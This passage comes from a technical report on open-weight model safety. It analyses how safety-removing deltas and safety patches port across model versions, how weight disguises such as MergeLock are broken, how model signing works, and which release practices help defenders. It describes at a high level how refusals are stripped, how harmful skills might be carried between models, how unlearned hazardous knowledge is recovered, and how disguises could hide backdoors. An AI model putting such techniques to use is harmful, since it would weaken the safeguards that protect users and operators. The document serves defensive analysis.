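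The starting models probably explain much of the rest. NeWTral repairs adapters for base models, which mostly have weak refusals or none. The safe adapter has to learn to refuse while also learning medicine or law, and it can do that in many ways. Fine-tunes of an instruct model start with the refusals that the developer trained into it. Those refusals are stored in the same place in every fine-tune, so one patch may be enough to strengthen them.

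*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) gives some support for this. It built a refusal direction from Llama 2 7B Chat, an instruct model, into a medical fine-tune of the same model, and the score for one automated attack fell from 31 to 4. The fine-tune had refused every plainly harmful request before the change, so most of its safety training had evidently survived, and a direction from the original model could still act on it.

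Adapters can be harmful on instruct models too. In another of the NeWTral experiments, specialist adapters had an average attack success rate of 54.1% on instruct models and 71.4% on base models. Two existing repair methods that rely on a single safety reference lowered the rate on instruct models only to 46.8% and 43.6%. But both methods remove or shrink parts of the adapter and do not add a safety patch. Nobody seems to have tried RESTA, SafeGene or the Safety Direction Adapter on the same adapters, which would be the obvious way to find out whether adding a patch works better.

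The figure of 0.028 is also weaker evidence against a single patch than it looks. If every correction had a shared part making up a sixth of its length, and the rest were unrelated, two corrections would have a cosine similarity of 1/6 × 1/6 = 0.028. Even weakly aligned changes can be effective. NeWTral's cautious network moved adapters by about a quarter of the distance to their safe twins, with a cosine similarity to the right direction of only 0.10, yet on Gemma 2 9B this alone cut the attack success rate from 68% to 14%. A fixed patch made from the shared part might therefore work better than the paper suggests, although this is speculation.

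Like the Safety Direction Adapter, NeWTral requires a separate download for each base model, but it calculates a new correction for each adapter. A clinic that runs an instruct model would need a NeWTral trained on adapters for that model. The Safety Direction Adapter takes minutes to calculate, while training a NeWTral for one base model took 64 pairs of adapters.

### What porting adds for an attacker

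A safety-removing delta that still works on the next version of a model saves an attacker from having to remove the safeguards again. How much this is worth depends on the cost of doing it again. For a delta ported to n later versions, the saving is roughly

n × (cost of a fresh removal − cost of porting and checking).

Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that removing a model's safeguards used to take time and deep expertise but has recently become far more accessible. According to the census, people published about 89 original safety-removed models a month in the 22 months before November 2025. Then a tool appeared that reduced the work to a single command, and the rate rose to about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. The number of accounts publishing originals rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055, and one account covered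 72 families of base models in 79 days.

The tool accounts for only part of the increase. A little over half of the new originals were attributed to it, which leaves about 150 a month that were not, more than the earlier total of 89. Some of these may also have been made with the tool, since many uploaders do not record their method. Either way, removing refusals from scratch is now so easy that porting saves almost no effort for most models. Porting could even take more effort, because a ported delta may keep only part of its effect and the attacker has to test it.

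More models may not lead to much more use, either. New applications built on these models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, before the tool existed, and 10a Labs links it to easier installation. A shortage of models was apparently not limiting developers, and porting would add more models without making them easier to install.

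Porting could matter more in three situations, the first of which involves very large models. In the census, 41% of entries have between 3 and 8 billion weights, a size that runs on a good home computer. Fewer people have the hardware to remove refusals from scratch on a model a hundred times larger, but adding a finished delta takes much less hardware.

The second is a delta that adds a harmful skill as well as removing refusals. Removing refusals directly from a new model makes it willing to help but teaches it nothing. If someone has fine-tuned a model on rare material about, say, a particular type of attack, porting the delta would carry that skill to a newer and more capable model without requiring the material. When Cao and colleagues moved a medical fine-tune from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, it kept about three quarters of its gain, which suggests that this could work. This seems a more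 serious worry than ported refusal removal, and the census does not measure it.

The third case would arise if developers learned to make safeguards hard to remove. Removing them from each new version would then take a lot of work, so a single removal that also worked on later versions would be very valuable. A developer who hardens a model this way would need to check that a delta from an older, unprotected version does not undo the hardening.

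Honest operators have fewer options than attackers. A clinic with no safety examples and no one who can train a model cannot easily make a new patch for each update, so a ported patch may be the only one it gets. Porting therefore probably helps defenders more than attackers at present, provided that someone tests the ported patch.

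## Publishing weights in a form that resists merging

An old delta works on a new version of a model only if each weight still has roughly the same function in both. A developer can break this match by publishing different weights that produce the same behaviour. Researchers developed this method to protect intellectual property, since a company that publishes a fine-tune may not want others to merge it into their own models. The method might also stop old deltas that remove safeguards from working on a new release.

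### Different weights, same function

WARP uses the same idea to hide what a developer has deleted. If part of a model multiplies its input by 3 and then by 4, it multiplies the input by 12 overall, and weights of 6 and 2 would give the same result.

The difference shows up when the weights are merged. If a sibling model, fine-tuned from the same base, has the weights 3.2 and 4.1, it multiplies the input by 13.12. Averaging its weights with 3 and 4 gives 3.1 and 4.05, which multiply the input by about 12.56, between the original 12 and 13.12. Averaging them with 6 and 2 gives 4.6 and 3.05, which multiply it by 14.03, more than either original. In a real model, errors like this build up from layer to layer until the output is useless.

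*A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) uses the term "symmetries" for changes to the weights that leave a model's behaviour intact. In an MLP layer, a developer can reorder the units, as in the earlier example of two small networks. Attention layers allow much more. Each attention head has a query and a key matrix, which determine how much attention each word pays to the others, and a value and an output matrix, which determine what information it takes from them. The model uses the query and key results only in combination, so a developer can multiply one by an invertible matrix A and the other by its inverse:

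(query × A) × (A⁻¹ × key) = query × key

This is like doubling the 3 and halving the 4, but with a matrix in place of the number 2. The same change works on the value and output matrices, using a second matrix, B.

### MergeLock and MergeGuard

*Model Unmerging* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a protection method called MergeLock. It draws random matrices A and B for every attention head, and each matrix mixes, reorders and stretches the head's weights. The developer keeps these matrices as a secret key and can give them to authorised users, who can then restore the original weights.

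The main tests used eight fine-tunes of the image model CLIP, merged in pairs. Merged models averaged between 78% and 91% accuracy when neither fine-tune was protected, and between 3% and 10% when one had MergeLock. Wang and colleagues report that performance fell by over 95% in most cases. The averages for each protected model fell by 89% to 96%, but several of the tasks have only ten possible answers, so random guessing would score about 10% on them.

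MergeLock is more limited in many current language models. These models track word order by rotating the query and key vectors, and *GaugeQuant* (2026) explains that this rules out most changes to the query and key matrices. The rotation does not restrict changes to the value and output matrices.

Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection*, took a different approach with MergeGuard, which makes real changes to the model in two stages:

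1. The developer fine-tunes the model with a penalty on large weights, which spreads what it learns over many small changes.
2. The developer finds the layers that matter most for accuracy and leaves them alone. In the other layers, MergeGuard subtracts the fine-tuning change from the most important weights. At the strength used in the paper, this simply returns those weights to their pretrained values.

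The protected model can still do its task, but merging dilutes and disturbs what is left of the fine-tuning. On a larger CLIP model, MergeGuard lowered the merged models' average accuracy from 84.5% to 40.3%, below the pretrained model's 65.1%. One merged Mistral model's score on school maths problems fell from 75.7% to zero.

Chen and colleagues report that protection lowers the model's performance by less than 1.5%, but its accuracy fell by more than four points on two of the eight image tasks. Their threat model does not include adapters.

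### How the pretrained weights give the disguise away

Wang and colleagues tried to undo MergeLock by aligning a protected model with another fine-tune, and recovered only 1 to 15 percentage points of accuracy. But they used only rotations, which cannot reverse stretching. In June 2026, Guo, Zheng and colleagues largely undid the protection by using the public pretrained model as a reference (*On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*).

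Their attack works because the changes from fine-tuning are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the pretrained weights, so a disguised fine-tune is almost a disguised copy of a model that anyone can download. Suppose two pretrained weights are 3.1 and 3.9, and the disguised fine-tune has 6 and 2 in their place. The developer evidently doubled the first weight and halved the second. Reversing this gives 3 and 4, which still include the fine-tuning. Two weights would allow only a rough estimate of the disguise, but a real disguise applies the same small matrix to hundreds or thousands of rows, so the fine-tuning hardly affects the estimate.

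A more complicated secret matrix would not stop the attack, because the matrix cancels out in Guo and colleagues' formula for attention layers. The attack recovers the same weights whichever matrix the developer chose.

The table gives results for merged models based on Qwen2-7B, averaged over tests of instruction-following, maths and programming. PaRaMS, an older method, reorders MLP units and rescales attention weights. MergeBarrier also changes how the MLP layers compute their outputs.

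| Protection | Merged model | Merged model after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | – |
| PaRaMS | 3.1 | 48.9 |
| MergeLock | 2.3 | 49.0 |
| MergeBarrier | 15.8 | 47.1 |

Guo and colleagues say that merged models recover up to 97% of their normal performance, but the MergeLock result here is above 99%. The attack needs no training data, and the attacker doesn't have to know whether or how a model is protected. MergeGuard resisted the attack better. On the smaller CLIP model, the attack raised merged accuracy from 34.0% to 50.6%, compared with 67.2% without protection.

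The paper's proof for attention layers is weaker than it sounds, because it guarantees only that the error in the recovered weights is no larger than the fine-tuning change. Anyone could achieve that by using the pretrained weights instead. The experiments are much more convincing, although some of the recovered skill may have come from the MLP layers, which MergeLock leaves undisguised.

Guo and colleagues also propose a defence, anchor-repulsive fine-tuning (ARF). During fine-tuning, it pushes the attention weights away from their pretrained values until the distance is about 5% of the weights' own size, and the developer then applies a secret matrix as before. The pretrained model is now a poorer reference. (The formula in the paper has this backwards, with the push starting only beyond that distance, which is presumably a misprint.)

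With ARF, merged accuracy on the smaller CLIP model was 4.6% before the attack and 27.4% after it. The protected model itself lost less than a percentage point of accuracy. ARF has the best result against this attack so far, but the attack still recovered about 40% of normal performance, even though ARF was designed to defeat it. MergeLock also looked secure until someone outside the original team tested it.

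### Protecting an adapter

A developer can't use MergeLock on an adapter alone, because the disguise cancels out only if it covers the base model's weights too. When Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied it to adapters alone for a CLIP model in *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape*, average accuracy fell from 88% to about 5%.

TRAP² trains an adapter to work at full strength and fail at any other strength. Merging often averages adapters, which reduces each one to half strength or less. Used alone, the protected adapters were as accurate as ordinary ones. But TRAP² might do little against porting, because people usually port a delta at or near full strength.

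### The deltas and XOR files of 2023

In 2023 several groups published fine-tunes in an incomplete form because Meta's licence for LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, did not let them distribute complete models based on it. LMSYS's *vicuna weights version* explains that the group released the first version of its chat model Vicuna as a delta, which users had to add to their own copy of LLaMA. Stanford did the same with its model Alpaca. These were ordinary deltas, so anyone could also try adding them to other models.

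OpenAssistant, a project to build an open chat model, used XOR files instead. XOR compares two files bit by bit and records a 1 wherever they differ. Suppose a weight is 7 in LLaMA (0111 in binary) and 8 in the fine-tune (1000). All four bits differ, so the XOR file contains 1111, and flipping all four bits of the 7 gives 8 again. But if another version of LLaMA has 6 (0110) at that position, flipping its bits gives 9 (1001), whereas an ordinary delta of +1 would give 7. In a real checkpoint, some bits set the scale of a number, so the error can be very large.

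An XOR file therefore works only with the exact original. OpenAssistant's instructions list a checksum (a short code that changes if the file changes) for every file before and after the conversion. OpenAssistant also warns that using the wrong version of any supporting software can produce weights that don't match.

These measures don't prevent merging for long, because anyone who follows the instructions gets the complete fine-tune and can subtract LLaMA from it to get an ordinary delta. A personal notes page, wener.me, lists a model from April 2023 that merged OpenAssistant's fine-tune with another group's adapter. Needing LLaMA was not much of a barrier either, since leaked copies circulated widely, according to the European Open Source AI Index.

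### Could a lab keep old deltas off a new version?

A lab could disguise a new version so that old safety-removing deltas no longer fit it. Suppose a model multiplies by two weights, 3 and 4, and an old delta lowers the second to 3. The product falls by a quarter, from 12 to 9. If the new version's weights are 3.2 and 4.1, the same delta lowers the product from 13.12 to 9.92, again by about a quarter. If the lab instead publishes those weights as 6.4 and 2.05, the product is still 13.12, but the old delta lowers it by about half, to 6.4 × 1.05 = 6.72. Errors like this throughout a model would probably break it. Jang and colleagues' results also suggest this, although they tested the reverse case, in which disguised adapters failed on an ordinary model.

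An old delta fits a new version only when the two versions' weights are close, but then someone can use the old version as a reference to undo the disguise. If the weights are far apart, the disguise is harder to undo, but the old delta probably would not have worked anyway. There may be a range in between where the delta would still fit and the disguise would hold, and a lab could try to reach it with something like ARF, though nobody seems to have tested this. The lab would have to disguise the new base model as well as the instruct model, because an undisguised base model would be an even better reference than the old version.

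MergeLock also disguises the wrong layers for this purpose. Transplant experiments traced refusals mainly to the MLP layers, which MergeLock does not change. An old delta that changes only those layers would fit as well as before, whether it strengthens refusals or removes them. Wang and colleagues chose to disguise the attention layers because MLP layers allow little more than reordering, which re-basin methods and Guo and colleagues' attack can reverse.

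Even a perfect disguise would not stop someone from fine-tuning the new version. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, tried to make this harder with SpecDef, which also changes weights without changing behaviour. It greatly enlarges the strongest directions in a few matrices and adds layers that cancel the effect. Training then becomes unstable unless its steps are very small, sometimes so small that the weights hardly change.

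SpecDef slows ordinary training, but Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker who knows enough about this type of protection can restore normal speed by making the model somewhat larger. They also retrained nine versions of Llama 3.1 8B that other methods had made to forget hazardous biology or protected against relearning it. With one choice of training settings, scores on a test of that knowledge rose from 20–34% to 61–64% for all nine, within about 70 training steps on average.

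Disguising the weights would mostly burden honest operators. A clinic's medical adapter would stop working on the new version, as would any third-party safety patch that changes the disguised layers. The lab could publish its own patches in the new form, but the clinic would have to retrain its adapter or get the secret key. A key that thousands of operators hold will not stay secret. Retraining may also need new settings, because *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) finds that standard training methods take different paths when they start from different weights that behave identically.

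The papers on merging measured the loss of skills such as image recognition and maths, not attack success rates, so there is no direct evidence that disguising weights preserves refusals. Blocking old deltas would also achieve very little until developers can make it harder to remove safeguards afresh. For now, a lab that wants its safety patches to spread should publish weights in their ordinary form.

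Malicious publishers can also use a disguise to hide a backdoor. An operator who subtracts the base model from a downloaded fine-tune would find large changes throughout the attention layers, which would make a backdoor there hard to pick out. The operator could first undo the disguise with Guo and colleagues' attack, then examine the much smaller change underneath.

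## Signing and releasing models, patches and adapters

A clinic that downloads a safety patch needs to know who made it and whether anyone has changed it since. The clinic can't tell either from the numbers in the file, but it can check both with a digital signature. An open standard for signing AI models has existed since 2025.

### Hashes and digital signatures

A hash is a short code calculated from a file. SHA-256, a common method, gives a 64-character code for a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the code identifies the file. The checksums that OpenAssistant published with its XOR files worked this way.

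A hash alone does not show who published a file, because someone who can replace a model on a web page can usually replace the hash beside it too. A digital signature ties the hash to a pair of keys. The publisher keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key.

RSA, an older signature method, works even with tiny numbers. Suppose the private key is 7, the public key is 3, the file's hash is 4, and every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 33.

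- The publisher calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16. The signature is 16.
- The clinic calculates 16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4. This matches the file's hash.

If someone alters the file and its hash becomes 5, the signature still gives 4 and the check fails. Making a valid signature for 5 requires the private key. Anyone could work out the 7 here because 33 is 3 × 11, but real RSA keys use numbers with hundreds of digits. Model signing normally uses a newer method that serves the same purpose with different mathematics.

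### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025. Two months later it published the file format as a standard, OpenSSF Model Signing or OMS. A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the settings and the rules for splitting text into tokens. OMS covers them all with one signature, as Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*:

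1. The publisher's software hashes every file and writes the names and hashes into a list, called a manifest.
2. It signs the manifest and saves the result as a separate small file, so the model's own files stay as they were.
3. The user's software checks the signature against the publisher the user expects.
4. It hashes the downloaded files again and compares them with the manifest. One mismatch is enough for the check to fail.

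Publishers can sign with an ordinary private key, but then they have to protect it for years. OpenSSF recommends Sigstore, a service for signing open-source software that avoids long-lived keys. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, describe how it works for models:

1. The publisher logs in to an existing account, for example with Google or Microsoft, and receives a token that confirms their identity.
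2. The software creates a new pair of keys for this one signature.
3. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to the account. The certificate typically expires after ten minutes.
4. The software signs the manifest and sends the signature and certificate to a public log, which accepts new entries but never deletes old ones.
5. The log returns a proof that it contains the entry, and the publisher no longer needs the private key.

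The proof in the last step consists of hashes. Suppose the log has four entries, A, B, C and D. Its operator hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs (A with B, C with D), then hashes the two pair hashes together to get a single root hash. To prove that A is in the log, the operator supplies the hash of B and the combined hash of C and D. The user combines these with the hash of A and checks that the result matches the published root. For a log with a million entries, 20 hashes are enough.

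The log of signatures can expose a rogue insider who signs models in a company's name, but only if the company checks the log for signatures it did not make. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents the log as protection against such an insider, but detection is a more accurate description. The log also lets users confirm that they received the same version as everyone else, not one prepared specially for them.

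Signing a model takes little compute. On a powerful server, Meiklejohn and colleagues needed about 1.5 seconds to hash and sign the files of Llama 3.1 8B. The largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion weights, took 32 minutes, nearly all of it for hashing. A user has to repeat the hashing to verify the model, but checking the signature adds only about six milliseconds.

### Adoption in 2026

As of July 2026, the latest release of Sigstore's model-signing software was version 1.1, from October 2025, which added support for hardware security keys. In OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), the project's lead, Mihai Maruseac, said that version 1.2 would follow soon. The software is in use, but the package page for *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still classes it as an alpha release.

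The chipmaker NVIDIA has gone furthest in signing its models. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, since March 2025 it has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue. IBM's *Signature verification* explains how to verify the signatures on the company's Granite models, but describes signing as an experimental feature that may change. OpenSSF's AI/ML WG (2026), the working group behind the standard, also lists the AI company Cohere as an adopter.

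OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that Kaggle, a model hub owned by Google, has tried. It signs each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle account as the identity. The hub then checks the signature and displays the result.

The main gap in model signing is at Hugging Face. In 2025, ralphbean, a developer on the project, noted in *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named* that the hub had no feature for signing the models it receives. Publishers can sign their uploads with their own keys, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 2% of models had such signatures. When almost everything on a hub is unsigned, a missing signature gives users no reason to suspect a model, so an attacker can leave it out.

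### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone who controlled a particular key or account signed these exact bytes, and that nobody has changed them since. This rules out some real attacks. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe accounts that impersonate well-known organisations, and cite researchers who found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, some of which could have let an attacker upload models under other people's names.

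A clinic that installs a signed adapter has to know in advance whose signature to expect, because a malicious publisher can validly sign a malicious adapter under their own name. With automatic signing, a thief who uploads through a stolen hub account would presumably get a valid signature in the owner's name. The owner could find it in the signature log, though possibly not before some people had installed the file.

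A signature also does not show that a model is safe. Meiklejohn and colleagues say that signing gives no information about what a model does or how its publisher made it. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group that includes Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft, warns that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. In EnchTable's tests, applying the RESTA patch to a medical fine-tune nearly tripled the success rate of attacks on the model, but a signature on the patch would still have verified.

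Checking a signature also doesn't detect tampering that happened before signing. In October 2024, news outlets reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had fired an intern for interfering with a training run. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends signing files as early as possible, ideally as soon as training produces them, and again at publication.

Signing does not stop someone who wants an altered model. A person who removes a model's safeguards can delete the signature file and share the rest, and people who download the altered model on purpose will not check for a signature.

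### Where the signatures stop applying

Suppose a lab publishes a signed instruct model and a signed safety patch in the form of an adapter. The hash of the model's weight file begins with a41, and that of the patch with 7c0. The lab puts a short text file in the patch's folder, saying that the patch fits the model with hash a41. The manifest covers every file in the folder, so the signature covers this statement as well. A clinic then does the following:

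| Step | Weight files on the clinic's disk | Do the lab's signatures still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads the model and the patch | a41 and 7c0 | Yes, to both |
| Loads the patch on top of the model | a41 and 7c0 | Yes, to each file; nobody has signed the combination |
| Merges the patch into the weights and saves the result | e93 | No |
| Compresses the merged model to four bits per weight | 2bd | No |

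The lab's signatures no longer apply once the clinic merges the patch, even though the clinic has used it as the lab intended. If the clinic passes the compressed model to a hospital, the hospital cannot use those signatures to tell whether the model contains the patch or was compressed without it and labelled "patched" anyway.

Hashes identify files, and the same weights can be stored in different files. Splitting a weight file in two produces different hashes but leaves the weights unchanged. The OMS software could avoid this problem by hashing each weight matrix separately, which its documentation mentions but the software does not yet support. Merging and compression would still change the hashes because they change the weights.

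It seems better for a patch to name the hashes of the weight files than a single hash of the whole folder, which OMS can also produce. Correcting a typo in the model's description would change the folder's hash, and the patch might then appear incompatible even though the weights were the same.

### Signed records of derivation

A derivation record is a signed statement of how someone made one model from others. The Coalition for Secure AI describes three kinds of signed claim. An integrity claim gives a model's hash, a provenance claim gives the process and inputs that produced it, and a property claim gives some other fact, such as a test score. The group says that anyone who fine-tunes, compresses or otherwise changes a model should sign the result afresh. In the example, the clinic would sign two provenance claims:

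- e93 is a41 with the adapter 7c0 merged at full strength.
- 2bd is e93 compressed to four bits with a named program and settings.

The hospital can check the clinic's signature on both claims and the lab's signatures on the two original files. If it doubts the first claim, it can download a41 and 7c0, do the addition itself and see whether the result has the hash e93. It would need the same software and settings, since a difference in rounding would change the hash. Fine-tuning is much harder to repeat exactly. Cryptographers have designed ways to prove, without revealing the data, that a training run took place as described, but Meiklejohn and colleagues found none that had been shown to be practical for large models.

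The first OMS format holds only one claim per file, but version 2 is meant to hold many. Maruseac gives the example of a claim that model B is a compressed copy of model A. One proposal puts each claim on its own line, which makes records easy to add but also, as he points out, easy to delete. Someone could remove the line with a bad safety test result and leave the good ones, so a clinic should not treat the absence of bad results as evidence that the model is safe.

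A record can also be false. The Coalition for Secure AI proposes that users stop trusting anyone they catch making a false claim. That should work for a hospital or a large lab with a reputation to lose, but an anonymous uploader can open a new account.

Most models in circulation lack even an unsigned record of the model they were derived from. *modelDNA* (2026) cites a finding that more than 60% of models have no documented parent, and notes that Hugging Face does not verify the parent an uploader names. Long chains of derivation are common enough to matter. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that 7% of downloads went to models at least two steps removed from the original.

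*modelDNA* tries to infer a model's parents from a sample of its weights, including the proportion of each parent in a merged model. It doesn't need the uploader's cooperation, so it could expose some false records. Watermarks are a less promising substitute because those that developers build into a model to trace its output can become undetectable after compression, fine-tuning or merging (*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026).

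### Release practices

Signatures and derivation records mainly help honest operators. The table assesses seven release practices, first for an operator who wants safeguards but may have hostile users, and then for a hostile person who holds the weights. Most of these assessments are inferences from the evidence on patches and porting, not recommendations from a source on open-weight models.

| Practice | Helps an honest operator? | Hinders a hostile holder? | Basis |
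|---|---|---|---|
| Binding a patch to exact versions | Yes | No | Coalition for Secure AI recommends recording inputs; a check at loading is an inference |
| Publishing full patched checkpoints | Yes, less so with a custom adapter | No | Inference |
| Releasing to everyone at once | Yes | No | Ament and colleagues advise coordination for software; inference for models |
| Withholding damaged models and extraction data | Only if the data is private | Slightly | Inference; some researchers already withhold such material |
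| Revocation lists | Yes, if software checks them | No | Inference |
| Screening by hubs | Yes | Slightly | Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking signatures; behavioural tests are an inference |
| Testing against known safety-removing deltas | Indirectly | No, but it informs the release decision | Inference |

**Binding a patch to exact versions** is the easiest of these to justify. It would catch mistakes like the code-writing adapter that was made for version 0.1 of a Mistral model but intended for version 0.3. But a patch often works on a close relative of the model it was made for, so software that refused every unlisted hash would deny some operators a useful patch. A warning and a test seem more sensible than a block. The publisher could also sign an additional statement for each new version it has tested the patch on.

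A full patched checkpoint leaves less room for operator error than a separate patch. The lab merges the patch and signs the result, so the signature covers the model that runs. The lab could also make and sign compressed versions, so operators wouldn't have to trust a stranger's copy. But the download for an 8B model is about 16 GB instead of a few megabytes, and a clinic still has to test its own medical adapter on the new checkpoint.

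**Simultaneous release** of patches for related models prevents attackers from studying the first patched model to learn how to attack those still unpatched. Hosting companies need advance warning, but each additional company that receives an early copy could leak it. A clinic that takes a week to test the patch is still exposed during that week.

**Withholding a damaged model** achieves nothing if the lab publishes a patch made by plain subtraction, because others can use the patch to reconstruct the model. Withholding makes more sense with a distilled patch like SafeGene. The lab can also withhold the harmful examples it used to cause the damage, but undoing safety training takes so few examples that this probably delays few people for long. It also makes the lab's results harder for others to check. But if a lab recovers people's addresses while testing an unlearning update, it should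 not publish the addresses or the prompts that produced them.

**A revocation list** would contain the hashes of files that a publisher no longer wants people to use. Software could check a signed list before loading a file. Sigstore's short-lived certificates don't replace such a list, because the certificate expires in minutes but the signature is designed to remain valid indefinitely. A patch that turns out to make a model less safe will therefore still pass the signature check. A list of hashes would miss merged and compressed copies, which is another reason to keep derivation records. Maruseac describes using GUAC, an OpenSSF program that collects such records, to find every model trained on an outdated dataset. The same search could find every recorded model that contains a faulty patch. However, a hostile user could use the revocation list to decide which old versions to keep.

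**Hub screening** can involve checking a model's signature or measuring an adapter's effect on refusals. The Coalition for Secure AI wants hubs to check signatures when they receive a model, and suggests that they could reject files with invalid or incomplete ones. This would stop some impersonation, but a model openly labelled as having no refusals would still pass if its uploader had signed it properly. A hub could also measure how each adapter affects refusals and publish the result as a signed property claim. A clinic choosing between medical adapters would find that result more useful than a "signed" badge. These measurements would do little to stop people from deliberately removing safeguards, since copies also circulate on other hubs and private disks.

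**Testing a new version against known safety-removing deltas** only requires adding each delta to the new weights and running a set of test requests. If an old delta still works, the new model's refusals could be removed on the day of release, so the lab should not count on them when deciding whether to publish the weights. If the delta fails, the lab should be only mildly reassured, because refusals are easy to remove afresh from most models. The Singapore Consensus recommends a stricter test, which is to judge open models by the harm they could do after malicious fine-tuning. Known deltas that carry a harmful skill are useful in that test too, because the lab's own testers may not have the rare material used to teach the skill.

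### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Someone who has a model's weights and wants to misuse them can ignore every signature, list and patch, but cannot simply unlock knowledge the model never acquired. Developers can try to remove dangerous material from the data before pretraining. In the second update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that this filtering prevents misuse of open-weight models more robustly than changing the model afterwards. It seems to work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. Bengio, Clare and colleagues caution that developers can't be sure of finding all the dangerous material in a huge dataset, and that filtering can make a model less useful.

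That trade-off is hard for programming. Bengio and colleagues point out that strong coding ability is very valuable for legitimate work, but that people could also misuse it for cyberattacks. Much of hacking is probably ordinary programming used for hostile purposes, and no lab wants to filter out ordinary programming. Filtering may work better against biological weapons, because the dangerous knowledge is more specialised.

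Filtering the training data gives a worse answer both to a hostile user of a clinic's model who gets past the refusals and to someone who has downloaded the weights and removed the refusals. It also avoids the problem with unlearning updates, because nobody can compare two versions to find out what is missing if the lab never releases an unfiltered one. However, the lab has to filter before training, and filtering does nothing about models that are already public.

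Someone who has the material that was filtered out can still fine-tune the model on it and share the delta with people who never had the material. A lab that relies on filtering therefore has particular reason to test new versions against deltas that add dangerous skills, as well as those that remove refusals.
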